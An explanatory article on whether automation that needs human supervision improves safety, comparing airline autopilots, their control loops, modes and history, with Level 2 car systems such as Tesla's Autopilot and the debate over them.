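# Aircraft autopilot and partly automated cars: how automation that needs human supervision can still improve safety

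## The comparison between aircraft autopilots and partly automated cars

An aircraft autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or follow a path that the pilots have set. It controls airliners for most of each flight, but the pilots must watch it and take over when it fails. Since the mid-2010s, drivers have been able to buy cars with a system that looks similar. It steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. Engineers call this partial driving automation. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, released in October 2015 and named after the aircraft system.

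Aircraft autopilots and partly automated cars both need human supervision, yet airline travel has become very safe. This raises the question of how a machine whose mistakes a person has to catch can make travel safer than a competent person working by hand, and whether the answer for aircraft also applies to cars.

Automation is supervised if a person must watch it and be ready to correct it at any moment, and unsupervised if nobody has that duty and the system must handle its own failures. The distinction depends on what the person has to do rather than how good the system is, so a driver who must keep watching an excellent system is still supervising it.

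An airline crew stays busy while the autopilot flies. The pilots choose a route, altitude or heading and enter it, check that the aircraft follows it, monitor weather and fuel, and talk to air traffic controllers. CleanTechnica's *What Is Tesla Autopilot?* (2019) quotes guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that recommends using the autopilot for time-consuming tasks so that the pilot can attend to the overall state of the aircraft and the flight. Under the guidance, pilots should also be ready to fly by hand in case of "autopilot failure or misprogramming", so the crew must catch its own wrong entries as well as the machine's faults. Automation is still expanding to more of the flight. In December 2026, *World's first commercial airplane gets OK for auto takeoff* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported the first approval of automatic take-off for a commercial airplane.

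### Who watches the road and who handles a failure

For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. Some of the official names, such as "conditional" and "high", are vague to a newcomer, but the levels become clear if one asks who watches the road and who has to act when something fails.

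| Level | Official name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, under limited conditions | System | A person, who must take over when the system asks |
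| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives, under limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives wherever a typical driver reasonably could | System | System |

Automation is supervised at Levels 1 and 2 and unsupervised at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat may sleep. If a part fails or conditions reach the limits of what the car can handle, the car must bring itself to a safe state without help, for instance by pulling over. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as its current example of this level.

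Level 3 is hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised. The person need not watch the road, but must stay fit to take over, and the system must request a takeover early enough for a proper response. Under the standard, the person is also expected to notice an obvious breakdown, such as a broken suspension, without any prompt. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, counts Level 3 as supervised in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), because he reads it as requiring the driver to monitor the car and intervene even without notice. The standard is milder, since it explicitly states that the user need not supervise.

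SAE International's scale of driving automation excludes automatic emergency braking because the system brakes only briefly, when a collision is imminent, and leaves the driving to the driver. Many cars have both emergency braking and a Level 2 system, so it is easy to credit one with the benefits of the other.

A Level 4 car does not necessarily drive better than a Level 2 car. According to the standard, driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been at Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature and what it tells the user to do. "Level 2" therefore means that the driver must watch, but it does not indicate how often the system errs.

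Some researchers think the levels are the wrong tool for safety. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, object that the scale describes what the machine can do and leaves the person with whatever remains. Specialists use the term "leftover allocation" when engineers automate every task that the technology permits, whether or not a human can do the job that is left. At Level 2 that job is mostly watching for rare events, which people do badly for long stretches. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the teammate has the instructions. The driver knows only that the teammate may drop the task without warning, that the driver must then finish it at once, and that any failure will be the driver's fault. *Unsafe At Any Level* adds that Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, never meant them as a prescription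 for design.

In the standard's defence, SAE International presents it as descriptive and says that it imposes no requirements on anyone. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, says that the document began with common terms for engineers and expanded over time to recognise human roles. The 2021 edition lists the driver's duties at each level, so the criticism that it forgets the person is too strong. But drivers may not perform these duties. In the standard's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". That rule is sensible for classifying products, but the neglect matters more to anyone judging whether a car is safe, and the level cannot reveal it. The criticism therefore applies mainly to regulators and companies that treat a classification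 as if it settled a question about safety.

### The argument from aviation

The case for supervised cars that draws on aviation can be set out in five steps.

1. Autopilots fail and make mistakes, so a crew must supervise them.
2. Airline flying became much safer as crews came to use them.
3. So automation that needs supervision can make travel safer.
4. A driver who watches a partly automated car is in much the same position as a crew.
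5. So partly automated cars, under supervision, can be safer than cars that people drive by hand.

Step 1 is not in dispute. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if automation caused some of the improvement, and much else in aviation changed over the same decades. In *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, puts the fall in the fatality rate of US airlines since the mid-1990s at 80%. He credits voluntary collaboration, in which airlines freely share what they learn about safety problems. Automation may well have contributed too, but we cannot tell how much from the overall trend. To find out, we have to look at the kinds of accident that automation could plausibly prevent.

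Most of the dispute is about step 4, because pilots have training, colleagues and usually time to respond, and drivers often have none of these. If step 4 is wrong, that doesn't show that supervised cars are dangerous. Step 3 would still be true of aircraft, and step 5 might still be true, but its supporters would have to establish it from car crash records, without relying on evidence from aviation.

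### Three claims that need different evidence

Step 5 concludes only that supervised automation *can* outperform manual control. In public debate, this claim often appears with two stronger ones: that a particular car system already does so, and that this system is nearly ready to drive alone. Tesla's German website presents all three close together. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the page promises a car that drives "almost anywhere" under the driver's active supervision, describes the system as "7x safer" than human drivers, and closes with a section titled "The future is autonomous" that promotes Tesla's Robotaxi and Cybercab.

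One solid example is enough to show that supervised automation can beat manual control, and aviation is the obvious place to look for it.

Finding out whether a particular car system is safer than manual driving requires comparing crashes with and without it, on similar roads, in similar cars and with similar drivers. A record of safe flights, however long, cannot replace that comparison. Tesla's "7x" figure doesn't provide it either, since the company's footnote gives the estimated US average as the benchmark, and that average includes older cars and different kinds of trips. Tesla also states on its website that Teslas "with active safety features and FSD (Supervised) engaged" have fewer collisions than those driven without. FSD (Supervised), or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is the company's more advanced driver-assistance product, and the active safety features include automatic emergency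 braking. As worded, the claim combines the effects of both, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the continuous steering that the driver has to supervise.

A crash record from supervised driving doesn't show whether a car is ready to drive alone, because it measures the car and the driver together. If the driver grabs the wheel in time, no crash enters the record. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) describes a video from the first days of Autopilot by a Model S owner whose car swerved over the double yellow line toward an oncoming vehicle. The owner, who admitted to having ignored warnings, jerked the wheel back and wrote that a devastating head-on collision would otherwise have followed. The statistics of supervised driving count this trip as safe, although it would probably have been fatal with nobody at the wheel.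 A system could therefore make supervised driving safer, and have an excellent crash record, while remaining far too dangerous to use without a supervisor.

### Who makes the comparison and who disputes it

Tesla has made the comparison since it launched Autopilot. GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot* quotes the company's announcement that the system works "like the systems that airplane pilots use when conditions are clear", with the driver still responsible for the car. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review the same month that drivers must keep control and responsibility, as with autopilot in airplanes. A year later, California proposed to stop carmakers from using terms like "autopilot" in advertising, and CleanTechnica (2016) reported Tesla's reply that Autopilot makes a car no more autonomous than an aircraft autopilot makes a plane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has pointed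 out that planes with an autopilot still have pilots who must pay attention.

In these statements Tesla mostly used aviation to explain the driver's duty and to defend a name. It also said that the system makes driving safer, but it did not offer the airlines' safety record as proof. The comparison is a fair account of the driver's duty. InsideHook's *The Controversy Over Tesla Autopilot, Explained* quotes an FAA handbook that defines an autopilot as a system that keeps an aircraft in level flight or on a set course, which falls far short of replacing the pilot. The article nonetheless argues that the defence fails on closer inspection, and the weakness is in what car buyers take the word to mean. Many drivers come across it in an advertisement, without the training in an autopilot's limits that pilots receive before using one.

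Regulators have sided with the critics on the name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading terms for Tesla's driver-assistance features, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reported that Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot brand in the state. By October 2026 the company had also renamed its more advanced system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry objected that the old name promised more than the system does. Lambert notes that it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. These decisions concern what customers will believe and do not settle whether the systems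 prevent crashes.

The best-known scientific warning comes from three researchers who take the likeness between cockpit and car seriously: NASA research psychologist Stephen Casner, cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins and design expert Donald Norman. They wrote a paper in 2016 on the challenges of partially automated driving. In his own summary, *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) argues that the most dangerous stage on the way from manual to full automation comes when the automation is nearly complete. Users stay alert when a system fails often, but if it almost never fails, their attention drifts and they then have to step in suddenly after hours of nothing. Norman calls the legal requirement that drivers be ready to take over "very misguided". He objects to stopping at partial automation but does not oppose automated cars, and he lists among his earlier essays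 one titled "Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers: We Need Automation Sooner, Not Later".

Norman's page also corrects the paper's account of the crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show in 1988. The paper had described it as a fight for control between crew and automation. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who had also worked for Airbus, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. Three experts had repeated a rumour about a famous accident without rereading the official report. Norman accepted the correction and said, reasonably, that the argument did not depend on the example.

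Casner accepts half of the comparison. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, he says that cars in 2017 "equal airplanes in 1983", meaning that aircraft could already fly themselves then, from just after take-off up to and including landing. He says the same conversation has reached cars 33 years later. But he rejects the suggestion that a driver has a pilot's chance to recover, because a pilot at cruising height usually has minutes and a driver may have a second. Hutchins objects to the idea that the levels of automation represent progress towards full automation. The US road safety regulator then used an older scale with its own numbering, on which Scientific American placed the Model S at Level 3. Hutchins said that such scales encourage people to see "steps on the same path", whereas automation that relies on a human standby leads in a somewhat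 different direction from automation that needs none. If he is right, years of refining a supervised system do not by themselves make an unsupervised one achievable.

Koopman thinks it reasonable to ask an ordinary driver to supervise a car that keeps its lane and its distance on a highway, provided that the car monitors the driver effectively. He argues that untrained drivers cannot safely supervise a car that can also make turns at intersections. He would treat such a car as a test vehicle that needs a specially trained operator, which conflicts with selling the public a product for driving almost anywhere.

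Hart, the former NTSB chairman, is more hopeful about automation than any of these critics except perhaps Norman. Driver error is usually said to play a part in more than 90% of road crashes, and Hart sees phenomenal potential in removing the driver. But he calls the theory somewhat simplistic, because people also design, build and maintain the machines, and can make errors there too. He says the human operator can be the least reliable part of the system, but can also be the part that adapts when something happens that no designer foresaw. He faults carmakers for automating whatever the technology allows with little thought for the person who has to work with it, as aviation did at first. He also points out that commercial aviation still has pilots after decades of automation, even though it operates in surroundings far more orderly than a street.

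## How an aircraft autopilot works and how it developed

An autopilot controls an aircraft by feedback. It measures what the aircraft is doing, compares that with a target, moves the controls to reduce the difference, and measures again. Inventors had a working version before the First World War, and autopilots still use the same principle. The first ones could only keep an aircraft level, whereas a modern airliner's autopilot can follow a complete route, including its planned altitudes and speeds.

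### The control loop

An autopilot holds a chosen bank angle (how far the wings tilt to one side) by repeating five steps, many times a second in a digital system.

1. A sensor measures the aircraft's attitude, meaning its tilt relative to the horizon. The classic sensor is a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft moves around it.
2. A computer subtracts the measured bank from the target bank. The difference is the error.
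3. The computer converts the error into a command for the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips that roll the aircraft.
4. A servo, a device that turns electrical commands into motion, moves the ailerons.
5. The aircraft rolls, and the sensor measures the new bank.

Step 3 needs a rule, which engineers call a control law. A simple one for bank angle is:

aileron command = K1 × (target bank − actual bank) − K2 × roll rate

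K1 and K2 are constants that engineers choose to suit the aircraft. The first term rolls the aircraft towards the target, and the second slows the roll. As an illustration, suppose both constants are 0.5 and the aircraft starts with level wings and a target bank of 25 degrees. The error is 25 degrees and the roll rate is zero, so the command is 12.5 degrees of aileron. When the aircraft has reached 15 degrees of bank and is rolling at 8 degrees a second, the command has fallen to 5 − 4 = 1 degree. At 20 degrees of bank and 6 degrees a second, it is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 degrees, so the ailerons already oppose the roll although the aircraft is still 5 degrees short. Without the second term, the ailerons would roll the aircraft towards the target until it got there, and its momentum could carry it past.

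This law cannot fully correct for a constant push on the aircraft. If one wing holds more fuel than the other, the aircraft may need one degree of aileron to keep from rolling. The law keeps the ailerons deflected only while there is an error, so the aircraft would settle two degrees from its target. Designers therefore usually add a third term, which grows for as long as an error persists and eventually removes it.

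### From bank angle to route

An autopilot reaches the heading, altitude or route a pilot wants by using one control loop to set the target for another. To reach a heading, an outer loop compares the actual heading with the target heading and sets a target bank angle for the inner loop. That angle might be two degrees for each degree of heading error, up to a limit. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, describes the same sequence. The system finds the current heading and bank, works out the size and direction of the turn, picks a bank angle that is usually no more than 30 degrees, and then moves the controls.

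The loops work together when, for example, air traffic control tells an airliner flying north at 250 knots to turn east. The pilot turns a knob to the new heading, which creates an error of 90 degrees. At two degrees of bank per degree of error, the target bank would be 180 degrees, which is upside down, so a limiter holds the target at 25 degrees. The inner loop rolls the aircraft to that angle and keeps it there.

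The rate of turn follows from the forces on the aircraft. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift carries the weight and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round the curve. With lift L, mass m, speed V and turn rate ω:

L × cos(bank) = m × g

L × sin(bank) = m × V × ω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

ω = g × tan(bank) / V

At 250 knots, V is 128.6 metres per second, and the tangent of 25 degrees is 0.466. The turn rate is 9.81 × 0.466 / 128.6 = 0.0356 radians per second, or about 2 degrees a second, so a 90-degree turn takes about 44 seconds. The real turn lasts somewhat longer, because the aircraft takes time to roll into it and the bank target starts to shrink once less than 12.5 degrees of the turn remain. At 450 knots, the same bank would give 1.1 degrees a second, and the turn would take about 80 seconds.

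Banking also affects height. At 25 degrees of bank, the wings have to produce about 10% more lift than in straight flight, or the aircraft sinks. A second set of nested loops corrects for this by turning an altitude error into a target vertical speed, and then into a target pitch (how far the nose points up or down). The innermost loop moves the elevators on the tail to reach that pitch.

To follow a route, the autopilot needs one more layer, a navigation computer. The computer measures how far the aircraft is from the line between two waypoints and the angle between its path and that line, then calculates the target bank angle that will bring it back. It must also start turns before the aircraft reaches a waypoint. At 250 knots and 25 degrees of bank, a turn has a radius of 3.6 kilometres, so in still air the aircraft must begin a 90-degree turn 3.6 kilometres before the waypoint. At 450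 knots and the same bank angle, the distance is almost 12 kilometres.

### From level flight to complete routes

Lawrence Sperry, a young American pilot, developed the first gyroscopic autopilot around 1912 with support from his father's instrument company. HistoryNet describes a 40-pound box in which gyroscopes spun at 7,000 revolutions a minute. When the aircraft tilted, it moved around the gyroscopes, and a linkage opened valves that let compressed air drive pistons to move the control surfaces. This formed a complete feedback loop without electronics. At a safety competition on the Seine in June 1914, Sperry flew past the judges with his hands in the air. On the next pass, his mechanic climbed about seven feet out along the wing. His weight made the aircraft bank briefly before it levelled itself. On the last pass, both men were out on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

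Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* recounts that one commentator concluded the human factor could "now be entirely eliminated". The flight tests gave less reason for confidence. The US Navy assigned Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to supervise Sperry's trials, and HistoryNet reports that he tended to grab the controls whenever the device seemed slow. On one flight he resisted the habit but waited too long, and the aircraft flew into the water. Both men were soaked but otherwise unhurt. The problem of supervisors stepping in too early or too late therefore predates airline autopilots.

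Few people used the invention for more than a decade. The French military tested it during the First World War and found that it was too heavy and hindered sudden manoeuvres. Gyroscopes first proved useful as instruments for the pilot. A pilot who cannot see the horizon in cloud does not feel a properly banked turn, because apparent gravity still points at the cockpit floor. Aircraft drifted into such turns and their noses dropped, and pilots who pulled back on the stick tightened the spiral. A gyroscope can show the bank because it keeps its orientation, whereas a pendulum follows the same false vertical that the pilot feels.

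Pilots accepted the autopilot once they had too much else to do. By the early 1930s they were expected to navigate by radio, talk to the ground and read a panel of instruments, often at the end of a tiring flight. *Flying Blind* compares the autopilot's value to that of an extra person in the cockpit. TIME reported that the pilot of a three-engined Ford airliner scarcely touched the controls between take-off and landing on a trip from Ohio to Washington and on to Long Island. In 1933 Wiley Post flew solo around the world with a Sperry autopilot, which kept his aircraft straight and level when he fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies. Airliners also began to carry autopilots in the 1930s.

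These autopilots could hold an attitude and a heading, though not always well. The A-3 autopilot on early Boeing B-17 bombers had slow servos and often overcorrected, especially in rough air. Its successor, the all-electric A-5, also measured how quickly the aircraft was departing from its path, the kind of information the roll-rate term supplies in the control law above.

Radio signals allowed autopilots to follow a path to the runway. An instrument landing system sends two beams from the runway, one marking the centreline and the other the angle of descent. The aircraft's receiver measures how far the aircraft is from each beam, and the autopilot can treat that distance as the error in an outer loop. Pilots call this a coupled approach. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control from take-off to landing, and two years later the inventor Bill Lear received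 the Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation award, for an autopilot with automatic approach control.

The pilot still had to control speed. An autopilot that controls only the elevators can hold an altitude or an airspeed, but not both. If the aircraft levels off after a descent and the pilot forgets to add power, it slows down, and the autopilot raises the nose to hold the chosen altitude. Eventually the wing stalls, meaning the airflow separates from it and much of the lift is lost. The autothrottle addresses this with a separate feedback loop that adjusts engine power based on measured speed. A commercial aircraft first carried one in 1956. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, place autothrottles among the cockpit innovations of the 1960s.

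Flight management systems next automated the choice of headings, altitudes and radio courses, which pilots had previously set one after another. A flight management system stores the whole route, calculates the path and speed for each part of it, and passes them to the autopilot and autothrottle. Banks and colleagues write that Sperry Flight Systems created the first one in the mid-1970s, that it became standard on the Boeing 757 and 767 in 1982, and that by 1984 it was standard on Airbus and Boeing aircraft generally. With these systems, a crew could make a mistake long before it affected the flight, because a wrong waypoint may have no effect until hours later, whereas a wrong heading turns the aircraft the wrong way at once.

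Banks and colleagues also credit the flight management system with cutting the cockpit crew from three to two. It reduced the workload, but it was only part of the reason. Other automatic equipment took over most of the work of the third crew member, a flight engineer who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Smaller jets such as the Boeing 737 and the Douglas DC-9 had been flying with two pilots since the 1960s, and Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, traces a longer decline from five people in the cockpit to two.

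### Fly-by-wire and flight envelope protection

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's control column to the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with a digital version of this system. Since every command now passed through software, engineers could program limits into it.

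The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which an aircraft flies safely. Flight envelope protection resists commands that would take the aircraft outside it. This protection is separate from the autopilot and keeps working when a pilot flies by hand.

The Airbus A320's flight-control software helps protect against a stall, which happens when a wing's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. In ordinary flight, pulling back on the sidestick commands a tighter upward curve. As the angle of attack approaches the limit, the stick's position starts to set the angle of attack instead, and pulling it all the way back gives the highest safe value, just short of a stall. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can therefore pull back as hard as possible and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce.

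Airbus's software also limits how far the aircraft can tilt, to 67 degrees of bank and 30 degrees of pitch according to Xu. The bank limit makes sense because in a level turn at 67 degrees the wings have to carry about 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, which is roughly the load that regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand in manoeuvres.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft make it harder to exceed the limits, but a determined pilot can still do so. Engineers call the Airbus approach "hard" and Boeing's "soft". Supporters of hard limits argue that they prevent a startled pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft by pulling too much. Supporters of soft limits reply that no designer can foresee every emergency, and that a crew might need to exceed the limit to survive. Banks and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which most accidents that came from a mismatch between crew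 and automation involved Airbus aircraft, while Boeing aircraft had more accidents of other kinds. These counts can't show which approach is safer without the number of flights each maker's aircraft flew, and the two makers' cockpits also differ in other ways. Xu concludes that both have very low accident rates, with too few accidents for a full scientific comparison.

Another difference between Boeing and Airbus aircraft affects how easily a crew can supervise the automation. According to Xu, a Boeing's control column and thrust levers move while the automation is flying, but an Airbus's sidestick and thrust levers stay still. A Boeing pilot can therefore see or feel what the automation is commanding, while an Airbus pilot has to read it from the displays.

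### Modes and the flight director

A mode determines which target the autopilot follows. The basic ones are much the same in a light aircraft and an airliner. The FAA's handbook chapter describes these:

| Mode | Target | What the autopilot does | What the pilot must still see to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | A compass heading | Banks to reach and hold it | The route, which this mode ignores |
| Navigation | A stored route or radio course | Steers along it | Altitude |
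| Altitude hold | The current pressure altitude | Adjusts pitch to stay there | Engine power, if there is no autothrottle |
| Vertical speed | A rate of climb or descent | Adjusts pitch to keep to the rate | Whether the engines can sustain the climb |
| Approach | The radio beams to a runway | Follows both beams with greater precision | Speed, if there is no autothrottle |

A pilot can also arm a mode so that it takes over when some condition is met. To climb to 7,000 feet, for example, a pilot enters that altitude, engages vertical speed mode at 500 feet a minute and arms altitude hold. Near 7,000 feet the autopilot leaves vertical speed mode, levels the aircraft and holds the altitude. If the pilot forgets to arm altitude hold, the aircraft climbs through 7,000 feet. The FAA calls this the most common pilot error in climbs and descents. On many systems, changing a setting while the aircraft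 is levelling off cancels the level-off, so the aircraft can also climb past 7,000 feet.

Airliners have many more combinations of modes. Xu counts dozens, since the autothrottle, pitch and roll each have their own modes, and there are at least five ways just to control a climb or descent. Crews follow all this on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the display that lists the engaged and armed modes. In the US, the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) already required an indication of the current mode and stated that the position of a switch was not enough. A switch shows what the pilot selected, but the system may have changed modes since then. False beliefs about the current mode have contributed to several accidents.

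The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to reach the target and shows them as bars on the attitude display. A pilot can fly by hand, keeping the aircraft symbol lined up with the bars, or engage the autopilot, whose servos carry out the same commands. Bombardier's *Automatic Flight Control System* (2005), part of the manual for a business jet, lists a third option, switching off the bars and flying from the instruments alone.

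The FAA describes a long-standing practice in which pilots switch on the flight director first, check that its bars show a sensible manoeuvre, and only then engage the autopilot. However, the bars look the same whether or not the autopilot is following them, so pilots sometimes think the autopilot is flying the aircraft when neither it nor a pilot is.

### Engaging and disconnecting

The FAA's design guidance for airliners, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), recommends that one switch engage the autopilot in both pitch and roll. If the flight director is on, the autopilot should adopt the flight director's current mode where possible. Otherwise it should start in a mode that barely disturbs the flight, such as levelling the wings and holding the present heading.

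An autopilot must be easy to disconnect, so each pilot has a disconnect button on the control wheel or stick, within reach of a thumb or finger and easy to find without looking. When the autopilot disconnects, for whatever reason, a light and a distinctive sound must warn both pilots, because one of them has to start flying immediately. The sound continues until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the button again. Loss of the autothrottle triggers only a caution, a less urgent alert.

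Autopilots differ in how they respond when a pilot pushes on the controls. Many disconnect if the push is strong, and *SE032*, a recommendation in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, says that they should be designed to do so. Some older or simpler ones stay engaged and keep opposing the pilot's input. If someone pushes the nose down while altitude hold is engaged, the aircraft leaves its set altitude and the autopilot trims the nose further and further up to correct the error. Trim is the setting that relieves a steady force on the controls, so the aircraft is badly out of balance once the pilot lets go. For this reason, the FAA's handbook tells pilots never to "help" an autopilot, and says that doing so has led to a total loss of control and a crash in more than a few cases.

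Autopilots can also disconnect unintentionally. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists causes including accidental presses of the disconnect button or the trim switch, activation of guidance for escaping wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), and faults in the fly-by-wire system.

### When a sensor fails

An autopilot depends on accurate measurements, so airliners carry several copies of each important sensor and compare their readings. If there are only two copies, a computer can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which is right. A third copy allows it to reject the reading that differs from the other two, although it will reject the correct one if the other two fail in the same way. If no reliable reading is left, the autopilot usually disconnects and sounds a warning, and the crew must fly the aircraft manually.

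An autopilot can disconnect without disturbing the flight, because the controls at first stay roughly where they were. The danger is greater if the autopilot has been compensating for a problem. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, for example, the autopilot adds more and more aileron to keep them level, and the flight looks steady to the pilots. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft rolls abruptly. In its guidance, the FAA therefore asks for an alert before that point, a principle it nicknames "bark before bite".

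Flight envelope protection relies on some of the same sensors as the autopilot. When an Airbus's flight computers lose reliable data, they switch to simpler control laws that lack some of the protections. A single fault can therefore disable both the autopilot and stall protection, leaving the crew to fly by hand.

An undetected fault is worse in one respect, because no warning sounds. Feedback corrects the difference between the target and the measurement, but it cannot correct an error in the measurement. An altimeter works out height from air pressure, and it reads correctly only if the crew enters the local pressure at sea level. If they enter a value 10 hectopascals too high, the autopilot will level the aircraft when the display shows 3,000 feet, but the aircraft will actually be about 270 feet lower.

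The US certification rule for airliners relies on pilots to correct some of these failures. Under *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the system may not create dangerous loads or deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions. But the rule "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". An autopilot can therefore meet the standard with faults that would be dangerous if nobody were watching. Automatic landings in fog leave almost no time for a correction, so they need equipment with more redundancy.

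### Targets that nobody has checked

An autopilot that works perfectly will still carry out a bad instruction. According to the FAA's handbook, an autopilot in heading mode flies the selected heading "until fuel starvation". If the pilot of a light aircraft sets a steeper climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the wing stalls.

Regulators have closed part of this gap for airliners. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) tightened the requirements for new designs to address known weaknesses. The resulting rule requires a means of keeping the automation from taking the aircraft well outside its normal speed range and, if the aircraft does leave that range, from guiding it to an unsafe speed. The display must also show armed modes and automatic mode changes.

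Speed limits and flight envelope protection concern the state of the aircraft, not whether it is going to the right place. The handbook mentions that tired pilots mix up 10,000 and 11,000 feet when they set an altitude. Both are ordinary altitudes, and an autopilot will hold either one, even if another aircraft is already there. Airliners have separate systems that warn of terrain and traffic, but these react when a collision is already possible. Someone in the cockpit has to catch the error by comparing the selected altitude with the clearance from air traffic control.

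## How much of a flight the autopilot flies

On most airline flights, the pilots fly by hand for the first and last few minutes and the autopilot flies the rest. Published figures for the hand-flown part range from 80 seconds to about a tenth of the flight. The figures that can be traced to a source are estimates or pilots' own reports, and no airline or regulator appears to have published an industry-wide measurement.

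### From take-off to landing

Pilots take off by hand, usually following the flight director's bars. The first approval of automatic take-off is too recent to have changed that.

US rules bar pilots from using the autopilot during the first part of the climb. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of how the FAA oversees cockpit automation, pilots may not use it below 500 feet after take-off unless the aircraft's manual gives a lower height and the FAA approves it. The FAA's *Revision to Minimum Altitudes for the Use of an Autopilot* (1997) made lower heights possible. A sample authorisation that the FAA (2014) issued with a later notice sets a minimum for each combination of airplane and autopilot version. A minimum makes sense because pilots have little time to respond to a fault near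 the ground. For example, an aircraft that starts to sink at 3,000 feet a minute from 500 feet hits the ground in ten seconds.

Many crews wait longer than the rule requires. Bob Coffman, an airline captain who sat on an FAA committee on pilot training, said airlines tell their pilots to engage the autopilot about a minute and a half after take-off, at around 1,000 feet (Lowy, 2011, *As planes become more reliant on automation*, an Associated Press investigation). The autopilot then normally flies the climb, while the crew enter new altitudes, headings and speeds as controllers assign them.

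In cruise, airlines must use the autopilot to hold altitude in airspace above 29,000 feet, where controllers now allow aircraft to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of at least 2,000. Lowy puts the threshold for compulsory autopilot use at 24,000 feet, but according to the Inspector General's audit, the reduced separation begins at 29,000 feet.

The autopilot usually flies the descent as well, increasingly along precise satellite-guided routes. Bill Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, told Lowy that pilots have to fly the new landing procedures with the autopilot on. The audit describes a looser rule for advanced arrivals and departures in general. The aircraft must have a working flight management system, but each airline decides how its pilots use the automation.

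Coffman said that the autopilot generally stays on until about a minute and a half before landing. In *We are told that planes basically fly themselves. How true is this?*, on his website Ask the Pilot, airline pilot Patrick Smith says that fewer than one percent of landings are automatic and that these are often more work for the crew than landing by hand.

Airlines differ in how much more hand-flying they allow. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, describes policies that range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. In the United States, the Inspector General's auditors found that two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where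 its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

### Where the published figures come from

Senior FAA officials told the auditors that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis existed to validate the figure. They may not have meant the autopilot alone, because the audit also counts the autothrottle as an automated system. The audit's table of automation levels classifies steering by hand as manual flying, even with the autothrottle controlling the speed and the flight director showing the pilot where to steer.

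The 80-second figure comes from Coffman, who told Lowy that pilots at commuter airlines, where chances to fly by hand are especially limited, may have the autopilot off for about that long on a typical two-hour flight. A day later, Gavett (2011) repeated the number in *Who's Flying Your Plane?*, an article for the US television programme Frontline, and credited Lowy's investigation. The article left out Coffman's name and the word "may", so one captain's rough estimate looked like a finding.

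Another version of the Associated Press story, the Jamaica Observer's *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (2011), gives about three minutes of hand-flying per flight. Coffman's minute and a half at each end of the flight also adds up to three minutes, so the three-minute and 80-second figures probably come from the same man.

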